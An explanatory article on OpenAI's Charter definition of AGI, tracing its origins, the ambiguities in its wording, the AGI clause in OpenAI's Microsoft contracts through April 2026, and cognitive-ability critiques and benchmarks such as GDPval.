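# OpenAI's definition of AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

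## What the 2018 Charter says and what its wording leaves open

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. Researchers, companies and forecasters define the term differently, and no definition is generally accepted. One of the best known comes from OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and later released ChatGPT. Its Charter, a short statement of the principles it meant to follow, was published in April 2018 and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

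Two commitments in the Charter depend on that phrase. The first is OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The second is a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that late AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

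That trigger is a forecast, so OpenAI could have to act on its promise well before anyone has AGI. The forecast also depends on how the vague definition is read, since the chance of "success" may be far higher for software that outperforms people at office work than for machines that also outperform them at roofing and nursing. OpenAI named nobody in the Charter to make the estimate. The meaning of AGI became more important later, when OpenAI and Microsoft tied licences and payments to it, though their contracts had terms of their own.

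### Older versions of the idea

People were describing AGI by the work it could do long before OpenAI existed. The earliest known use of the term is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Mark Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can do the thinking that people would otherwise have to do in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Unlike OpenAI's definition, his describes a kind of mind as well as its uses. Few people noticed the paper at the time. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, says the term spread because the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested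 it to him around 2002 as a book title, and that someone pointed out Gubrud's earlier use a few years later.

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, came closer to OpenAI's wording in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the main passages. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson's sample of jobs included computer programmer and paralegal, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. He expected colleagues to protest that this was far too difficult, and he answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of those jobs.

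Nilsson's reason for the test was that if anyone built human-level AI, machines would necessarily be able to take over "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay." Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quote this and adopt it as a practical goal for the field, because they thought human intelligence too varied for any fine-grained measure. But even if a machine with human-level intelligence can do most paid tasks, it does not follow that any machine that can do them has human-level intelligence. Nilsson himself argued against pursuing the goal with a collection of special-purpose programs. He wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. OpenAI's definition takes what Nilsson considered a consequence of human-level AI and makes it the definition of AGI, and critics who prefer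 to define AGI by mental abilities disagree with that step.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's drafters had Nilsson in mind. They credit nobody in the Charter, and describe it only as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the company. The following year, two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, came closer to an explanation in *The OpenAI Mission*. They wrote "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems", and asked readers to imagine a computer that carries out a range of activities "with minimal human input". They also compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company", pointing out that companies already surpass what any individual can do and can produce a great deal of value or harm. That comparison makes an economic measure a natural choice, since people don't judge a company by whether it thinks like a person.

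### The wording, phrase by phrase

The Charter doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be to count as "highly autonomous". A sensible reading is that the system needs about as much oversight as the person who would otherwise do the job, since human workers have managers and reviewers too and the phrase can't mean "without any supervision". This reading is still hard to apply in practice. Suppose a program drafts contracts and a lawyer spends ten minutes checking each one. If the check is a formality, the program is doing the work. If the lawyer catches a serious mistake in every fifth contract, only the program and the lawyer together outperform a lawyer working alone, so the program has not met the definition.

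OpenAI's definition also doesn't require a system to complete long projects, unless "highly autonomous" implies it. A system might do every hour-long piece of a job well and still be unable to do the whole job, because it loses track of how the pieces fit together. The working definition in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, specifies complex projects that last for months.

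The Charter's definition refers to "systems", but some readers drop the plural without comment. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, paraphrases the definition as being about "an autonomous system". The difference matters because the plural could cover a collection of narrow programs. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a "Kludge AI" made by combining many such programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, and it would not count as a general intelligence because it could not necessarily apply what it learned in one field to another. If engineers improved the kludge one occupation at a time until its parts beat people at most paid work, it would seem to satisfy the Charter's definition, even though no part of it could learn a new occupation. The word "general" in AGI suggests that such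 a kludge should not count, but nothing in the definition itself rules it out.

The same question comes up with real models. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* examined what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had demonstrated. A stronger internal model had produced one of the company's most striking results, a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, and Astra had formalised and verified it. AGI Society points out that abilities shown across several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. This matters a lot when judging whether Astra is AGI, but hardly at all when judging whether OpenAI has "systems" that fit the Charter.

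The Charter's phrase "outperform humans" leaves open which humans. They could be the median worker in each occupation, the expert, or the best person alive. METR's briefing specifies an expert level. The comparison has to be occupation by occupation, against people who do that work, because, as MIRI observes, probably no single person could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs.

The verb "outperform" also sets a higher standard than the older definitions do. Nilsson asked for acceptable performance, and Gubrud for systems that "rival or surpass" the brain. A machine exactly as good as people at every job would meet Nilsson's definition but not OpenAI's, if OpenAI's is taken literally. Gubrud would answer that the difference is small in practice, because a machine with human-level intelligence would probably outperform people anyway. It would work without breaks or fatigue, and its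 owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling.

That answer assumes the machine is affordable. AI Impacts (2014), a research group, separates human-level AI "at any cost" from human-level AI "at human cost", and considers the latter more relevant to economic questions such as job losses. A system might do a paralegal's work better than any paralegal but cost ten times the salary. It would outperform humans on quality, but no law firm would buy it. "Outperform" fits either reading, although "economically valuable" suggests that price should count.

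### How much is "most"?

"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. OpenAI doesn't say whether physical work counts. Nilsson's list included plenty of it, while METR's definition covers only non-physical work. Nothing in the Charter excludes it, so on a literal reading physical work counts and AGI needs very good robots. It is also unclear whether the definition includes unpaid work that is plainly valuable, such as caring for one's own children.

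Then someone has to choose a unit. Suppose every job consists of ten equal tasks, and AI is better than people at six of them. It outperforms humans at 60% of tasks and at none of the jobs. Hours and wages can disagree too, as in this invented economy:

| Kind of work | Share of hours | Share of wages | Spending after an 80% price fall in analysis, software and office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and software | 20% | 35% | 7 |
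| Other office work | 25% | 25% | 5 |
| In-person work | 55% | 40% | 40 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 52 |

If AI outperforms people at analysis, software and all other office work, but not at in-person work, it covers 45% of hours and 60% of wages. It then outperforms them at most economically valuable work if that work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. People who agree about what AI can do could therefore still disagree about whether it meets this standard.

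Wages look like the better measure of "economically valuable", but work that machines do well tends to get cheaper. Suppose that of every $100 spent on work, $60 goes to work AI does better than humans and $40 goes to in-person work. If the price of everything AI does better falls by 80%, and people keep buying the same amounts of everything at otherwise unchanged prices, spending on that work drops to $12. Its share of the total falls from 60% to 12/52, or about 23%, so AI no longer outperforms humans at "most" work by this measure, even though its abilities haven't declined.

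A much smaller price drop would also change the result. If the price fell by one third, spending on the automated work would drop to 40, equal to spending on in-person work, and any further drop would put it in the minority. Automated work could still keep its majority if people bought more of it because it was cheaper. After an 80% price fall, though, they would have to buy more than three and a third times as much as before, and even more if wages for in-person work rose in the meantime.

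Statisticians who track inflation face a similar choice between pricing a fixed basket of goods and updating the basket as shopping habits change. With a fixed basket of work, such as the work of 2018 at 2018 wages, the AI in the example meets the definition and continues to meet it. With a current basket, it meets the definition at first, then fails because it was so successful. Measuring work by hours doesn't avoid this problem. If firms hand all office work to machines and people stop doing it, the only human hours left are in-person ones, and AI outperforms people at 0% of the work they still do.

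According to MIRI, Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs, then decided it was enough to test whether they could, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. A capability test counts jobs that machines could do but employers have not yet automated. It still needs a list of jobs from a particular date, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a date. A fixed list seems better for anyone who wants a target that doesn't change, but it would become outdated. A machine could master the occupations of 2018 and be useless at the jobs people have in 2040.

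Unemployment figures would not show whether the Charter's definition has been met either. The Foresight Institute's article invokes comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties of different productivity usually both gain from trade, even when one is better at everything. People could therefore keep working in an economy where machines outperform them at most tasks, provided their relative strengths differ. The Charter's definition is about who does the work better, so it could be met even with full employment.

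### OpenAI's other wordings

OpenAI has never used only this definition. On 18 April 2018, about a week after the Charter appeared, OpenAI's communications director told Congress in written testimony that the aim was for "powerful artificial intelligence" to benefit everyone (Clark, 2018). A news article in The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), had already quoted the definition but explained it as making machines smarter than people.

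In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* restated the company's mission, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This wording drops the Charter's references to autonomy and economically valuable work. A system could therefore meet one definition but not the other. One that only answers questions might be smarter than people without being highly autonomous, and one cobbled together from separate parts could do most paid work without being generally smart. The document also calls the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which makes a sharp threshold look less important than it does in the Charter.

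In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale. As Goldman describes it, level 1 is the conversational chatbot, and level 2, "Reasoners", is a system that solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools. Systems at level 3 are agents that can take actions, at level 4 they aid in invention, and at level 5 they can do the work of an entire organisation. OpenAI's executives reportedly placed the company at level 1 and close to level 2. Goldman complains that the term AGI appears nowhere on the scale. AGI could be level 5, which resembles the "hyper-effective company" of 2019, but it could equally be level 4 or something beyond level 5. She also quotes OpenAI's description of its own structure, under which the board decides when the company has attained AGI.

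The most recent restatement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, repeats that the mission is to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity but doesn't define AGI. It also omits the promise to stop competing and start assisting. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes more loosely that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, with the 2018 definition and the promise unchanged.

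## The AGI clause in the Microsoft contracts, 2019 to April 2026

From 2019, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest early investor, included terms that would end some of Microsoft's rights or payments once OpenAI reached AGI. These terms became known as the AGI clause. The two companies rewrote them several times, changing what counted as AGI, who decided whether OpenAI had reached it, and what Microsoft would lose.

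| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What AGI would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | One system that meets the Charter's standard | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence, which covered only earlier technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | A similar standard, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's access to later models |
| 28 October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Exclusivity, research rights and the revenue share |
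| 27 April 2026 | No mention of AGI | Nobody | Nothing that the companies announced |

### A licence for everything short of AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had just created a for-profit subsidiary that capped its investors' returns. OpenAI (2019) wrote in its announcement that the obvious way to pay for computing power was to build a product, but that this would change its focus. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that the income would fund its work on AGI.

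Brockman also wrote the announcement. Instead of using the Charter definition, he described AGI as a system that could master a field of study "to the world-expert level", and master more fields than any one human. A system could fit that description by knowing a great deal, even if it couldn't do a job unsupervised.

The contract's own definition of AGI was closer to the Charter's. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit, and The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the definition. It is the Charter's definition in the singular, "a highly autonomous system", which makes it harder to count a collection of narrow programs as AGI. People could still dispute whether a product that passes tasks between several models is one system or many.

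OpenAI later said on a web page about its structure that the board "determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*). This was the board of the non-profit, which controlled the for-profit subsidiary. Once the board decided that OpenAI had attained AGI, the AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) and outside the other commercial terms, which "only apply to pre-AGI technology" (the same page, quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI*, 2023). Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), a report on testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirms that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI.

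The board therefore had a great deal of power over Microsoft's investment, but had to apply a very vague standard in using it. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that Microsoft probably found this easy to concede in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. Microsoft had more to lose as the models improved and its total investment grew to $13 billion.

### The profit test

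The largest part of that money was a $10 billion investment in January 2023. The companies did not disclose the 2023 agreement, but in December 2024 the technology news site The Information described it from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems had "the ability to generate" enough profit to pay its first backers, including Microsoft, the maximum they were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

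The contract most likely required a system to meet both the profit test and a Charter-style definition of AGI. The headline of Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* suggests that the profit figure replaced the Charter's idea, but the summary under it also says that AGI in the contract means AI that surpasses humans at "most economically valuable work". The Decoder, another news site, summarises the same report as a definition of that kind with "one key addition", the profit figure. The words "only when" fit this too, since they make the profits necessary for AGI but not sufficient. The evidence is a single news report and summaries of it, so it isn't conclusive.

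The $100 billion figure makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and the companies set the test at the total of those capped returns. This ensured that OpenAI couldn't cut Microsoft off before it could pay Microsoft in full. Microsoft was expecting a similar sum. According to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion. A footnote in the memo showed a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. If the profit test followed what investors were owed, and wasn't fixed at $100 billion, the profit OpenAI needed to meet it would also have risen.

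A profit threshold measures something different from ability because profits also depend on prices, costs and competition. Suppose that OpenAI's systems could do work that customers would otherwise pay people $500 billion a year to do, and that running them costs $100 billion a year. If OpenAI is the only seller and charges $300 billion a year, it earns $200 billion a year and reaches the threshold in six months. If three rivals sell equally good systems, the price might fall almost to cost, and OpenAI would earn very little with the same technology. The systems could outperform humans at most economically valuable work without ever counting as AGI under the contract.

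The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company can earn $100 billion from a product that does only a small part of the work people are paid to do. This matters less if the contract required both conditions, since such a product would meet only the earnings condition.

The phrase "ability to generate" also makes the test less precise than a dollar figure suggests, because OpenAI apparently didn't have to earn the money, only to have systems that could. The quoted passage sets no time limit either, and a business that makes $10 billion a year can generate $100 billion in ten years. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money in 2024 and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. If the test required actual profits, OpenAI probably couldn't have met it until well into the 2030s, but it could have done so much sooner if a forecast was enough.

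According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, Microsoft already had some protection. That is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 announcement of new terms, in which the companies presented Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models as new.

### Who gained from a declaration

OpenAI had good reason to declare AGI as early as it could. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, published just after the October 2025 deal, points out that a declaration would have let OpenAI regain control of its IP. Microsoft could use the technology until AGI was declared, so it wanted a declaration to be slow and difficult.

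Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, argued that the company would delay a finding of AGI so that Microsoft kept its licence. In November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him five days later, after which most of its members left. In his *Complaint* against OpenAI, Musk (2024) alleged that the new board was under Microsoft's influence and would have "every reason to delay" the finding.

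Musk therefore asked the court to rule that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was already AGI and outside the licence. He cited its score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and its superiority to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", which is less than "most" economically valuable work. No court decided the question. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that he dropped the suit a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. His later federal suit went to trial on other claims. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

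Musk was probably right that OpenAI had reasons to delay declaring AGI, but it had them whether or not its board was captive. It depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and the clause made it harder to get more of either. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considers changing AGI provision to allow further Microsoft investment* describes a December 2024 Financial Times report that OpenAI was discussing whether to remove the clause for this reason. Altman said that month that the founders had "no idea" at the start how much capital they would need. The right to declare AGI may have been more useful to OpenAI in negotiations than if it had exercised it.

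In 2025 OpenAI had good reason to bargain because it needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue profit alongside a stated public purpose. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and found that the 2019 investment had given Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that those rights covered the conversion. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year, and The Verge put the possible loss at up to $10 billion.

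Each company could therefore seriously harm the other. OpenAI could declare AGI, although the profit test would have made the declaration easy to dispute, and Microsoft could refuse its consent. They signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 and a definitive agreement on 28 October.

### The terms of October 2025

In the joint announcement, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) gave different end dates for different rights:

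| What Microsoft had | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Exclusive IP rights, and Azure API exclusivity | Until AGI |
| Rights to research IP | Until the expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the expert panel verified AGI |
| Rights to models and products, including post-AGI models | Through 2032 |

Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, and an API lets other companies' software use a model. Under Azure API exclusivity, customers other than US national security agencies could get API access to OpenAI's models only through Azure. The rights to post-AGI models were subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement didn't explain.

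The main change in procedure was that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself, which doesn't match the published terms. OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own authority, but it could still delay the process indefinitely, because the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI.

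Research IP meant the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, including models intended only for research or for use inside OpenAI. It did not otherwise include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), model architecture, the code for running and fine-tuning models, or IP related to data centres. Microsoft kept its rights to all of those. After a verified declaration, Microsoft could have kept selling OpenAI's models until 2032, but it would have lost access to the methods for making better ones. It apparently would also have had no right to a model that OpenAI kept for internal use.

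Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP for this before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which seem to be limits on the computing power used to train them. The companies gave no figure, but said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. Although Microsoft had strong reason to fear a declaration, it would have gained a little freedom from one, because the thresholds applied only before AGI was declared.

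Under the agreement, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models would last through 2032 whatever OpenAI declared, and Microsoft now owned about 27% of the company. GeekWire concludes that the agreement "defused" the clause, which is right for access to models, but Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on the panel. Reuters puts that share at about 20%, and GeekWire reports that OpenAI's revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would have saved at least $4 billion a year once the panel verified AGI, and more as its revenue grew.

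Much depended on the panel, but the companies published very little about it. They didn't name its members, say how it would choose between conflicting evidence, or give the definition of AGI it would apply. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the new arrangement was better than leaving the decision to OpenAI's board, which he considered a "huge conflict of interest", but he doubted that a panel could define AGI when nobody else could.

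The 2019 contract, since released, doesn't fill this gap, because the companies signed it years before they created the panel and, as far as the reporting shows, before they agreed on the profit test. If the test was still in force in October 2025, the panel would have needed people who could judge a financial forecast. If only the 2019 wording applied, the panel would have had to decide what "most" work means and how to measure it.

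Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass disaster risk to investors. Early bonds had unclear terms, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what the bonds covered. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a given place. Neither the "ability to generate" $100 billion in profits nor anything in the Charter definition was a trigger of that kind, though actual profits of $100 billion would have been.

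### From "unchanged" to unmentioned

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft published *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft*. According to the statement, Microsoft's terms had not changed, and neither had the contractual definition of AGI or the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it (OpenAI, 2026). The statement confirms that the contract still had a definition, but doesn't include it.

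Altman had already said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Nothing in the February statement suggests that either company treated this as a declaration under the contract. Reuters also cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Under such terms, achieving AGI would bring OpenAI money, whereas under the Microsoft clause it would have ended Microsoft's rights. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop at AGI, because he considered it a "near-term thing".

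Two months later the companies amended their agreement again. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, published on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could now offer all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share, while OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft one through 2030. OpenAI's payments would stay at the same percentage, subject to a total cap, and would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

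The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but several people inferred from it the same day that the clause had ended. Willison wrote that the phrase about technology progress ended the clause "as far as I can tell", and cited The Verge as reaching the same conclusion. The journalist Mary Jo Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, also took the phrase to mean that the "until AGI" condition was gone.

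The inference fits the October terms well. AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's exclusivity, but the amendment ended both without it. AGI would also have ended the revenue share, which now runs through 2030 regardless. Microsoft's rights to models and products already lasted through 2032, with or without AGI. Its rights to research IP were to end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030. The April announcement doesn't mention those rights or the panel, so the published text leaves open whether a verified declaration could still have ended them early. Brockman's remark in September 2026 that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger suggests that this provision had also been removed.

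When OpenAI gave up the clause, it lost the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI, but it gained a cap on the total. GeekWire cites a report by The Information that the cap is $38 billion. If OpenAI still pays about 20% of its revenue, it would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, whether or not it had achieved AGI.

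## The objection that it measures economic output and not intelligence

Many researchers think the Charter definition measures the wrong thing, because a machine could conceivably do most paid work without general intelligence, or be generally intelligent and still be bad at most jobs. They prefer a cognitive definition, based on mental abilities or the ability to learn.

### Skill and the ability to learn

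In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He used chess as an example. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using a general ability that also applies to many other tasks. A chess program may lack that ability, because its programmers did the work that required intelligence. Chollet concluded that a task demonstrates intelligence only if it consists of learning a broad range of new skills.

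Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account how much it already knew, how much experience it needed, and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Suppose two programs prepare tax returns equally well, but one trained on ten million returns and the other read the tax code and a hundred examples. They do equally well by the Charter definition, but the second is probably much more intelligent by Chollet's. Adding more occupations doesn't answer his objection if engineers prepare the system separately for each one.

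Chollet also offered part of a reply when he accepted that task performance is the right measure if "handling the task as initially specified is the end goal". People who pay for a tax return want a correct return and don't much care how the preparer learned to do it. But few jobs stay as initially specified. Tax law changes and clients have unusual circumstances, and a system that needed its engineers to adapt it every time would hardly be "highly autonomous". The Charter definition may therefore implicitly require considerable learning ability.

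Intelligence is also probably more than learning efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue that discusses Chollet's definition, treats learning efficiency as one manifestation of a broader idea. A judge who is slow to learn new software may still be very intelligent.

### Abilities that nobody pays for

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) compared OpenAI's definition with eight others in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They liked that it concerns performance rather than inner workings, and that economic value offers a possible measure of performance. They mainly objected that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They conceded that these abilities can have economic value indirectly, through the sale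 of a novel or the success of a chief executive, but doubted that prices capture all of them.

They also thought the definition implied that a system must be deployed before it counts, since an unused system produces no economic value. Law or ethics might keep a capable system out of the workplace, and they wanted potential to be enough. This second complaint is weaker, because "outperform" can describe what a system is able to do. A researcher can compare a program's work with a lawyer's without any law firm buying the program.

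In place of a single threshold, Morris and colleagues proposed levels:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system can reach each level narrowly, on a defined set of tasks, or generally, on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached level 5 narrowly. ChatGPT in 2023 was a general system at level 1, because it wrote short essays competently but did most other things less well. Each task compares the system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English is measured against that of people who can read English.

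Morris and colleagues placed OpenAI's threshold near level 4 and thought level 2 fitted many other definitions. OpenAI's standard looks very demanding on this scale, but its placement depends on whom the system has to outperform. If beating the median worker is enough, a system just above level 2 might qualify, at least for office work.

Like OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work", the framework from Morris and colleagues leaves its threshold imprecise. They offered no benchmark and hesitated to say what percentage of tasks a general system must pass, though they expected it to be very high. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel later objected to having only two categories of breadth and proposed five. Morris and colleagues did put autonomy on its own scale, whereas OpenAI combined it with capability. Under their framework, a company could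 build an AGI and choose to use it only as a consultant.

### Scoring mental abilities directly

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. It divides these abilities into ten domains worth ten points each, and adapts tests that psychologists give to people. A system needs all 100 points to be AGI.

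| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, the abilities that developers can most easily improve with training data, but only 28 of the other 70 points. It scored zero for storing memories, meaning it couldn't retain what it learned from new experience, which would be a serious handicap for an employee. GPT-5 is now several generations old, so its total is weak evidence about current systems.

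Critics quickly objected to the arithmetic. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, pointed out that a system scoring 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still gets nine points for speed, and asked whether such a system could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) contains a similar objection, that averaging lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence in another. This is a good reason not to read 57% as "more than halfway to AGI", but it doesn't undermine the 100-point threshold, because a system can reach it only with full marks in every domain.

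The cognitive definition's threshold is also a problem, because a deaf professor would lose points for auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) has since proposed another cognitive framework, arguing that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Choosing a cognitive definition therefore doesn't settle what to measure.

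Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", doesn't cover specialised know-how, and doesn't directly predict automation. They also left out physical abilities. On their account, the Charter definition measures something different, so a system could meet one definition and not the other.

### "Economically valuable" as a value judgement

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that a definition that singles out economically valuable work assumes other work is less valuable. If wages measure that value, an hour of corporate law counts as much as many hours of care work, and volunteering counts for nothing.

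OpenAI uses its definition to set a goal as well as to classify machines, and choosing a goal involves deciding what is worth building. If the company used the definition only to classify machines, one could reasonably reply that "economically valuable" describes what people pay for without praising it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) names OpenAI's definition as an example of a "Goal Lottery", in which incentives or luck lead people to adopt goals that lack scientific, engineering or social merit.

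This objection also applies to cognitive definitions. *Unsocial Intelligence* describes intelligence as a concept that, like "health", always mixes description with approval, and treats the decision to leave out physical tasks as a value choice too. The 2025 paper is also sceptical of Chollet's benchmark, because publicity encourages researchers to chase high scores on it. The value objection is therefore a reason to state and defend the values behind any definition of AGI, and OpenAI at least stated the main one.

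### The case for the economic standard

The best argument for the Charter definition is that it concerns the consequences of AI. If machines outperform people at most paid work, wages, employment and the power of whoever owns the machines could change, whether or not psychologists would call the machines intelligent. The Charter is about sharing the benefits of AGI and avoiding a dangerous race to build it, and for those purposes the effects matter more than the kind of mind that causes them.

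The definition also avoids disputes about mechanism. A program that drafts good contracts counts as doing that work, whether it understands them or only imitates understanding.

Defenders of the definition can add that anyone can check it against real work. Two benchmarks allow this, though both also show that the result depends heavily on which work is chosen.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital tasks, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and design files. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The best model,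 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time.

That was the result at launch, in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's own models had been improving roughly linearly on the test until then, so current models have very probably passed 50%. Passing 50% would still not show that AI outperforms humans at most work, because the test counts a tie as a success, while the Charter requires systems to outperform humans. The tasks also come with complete instructions, whereas in a real job, finding out what the client needs is often a large part of the work. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

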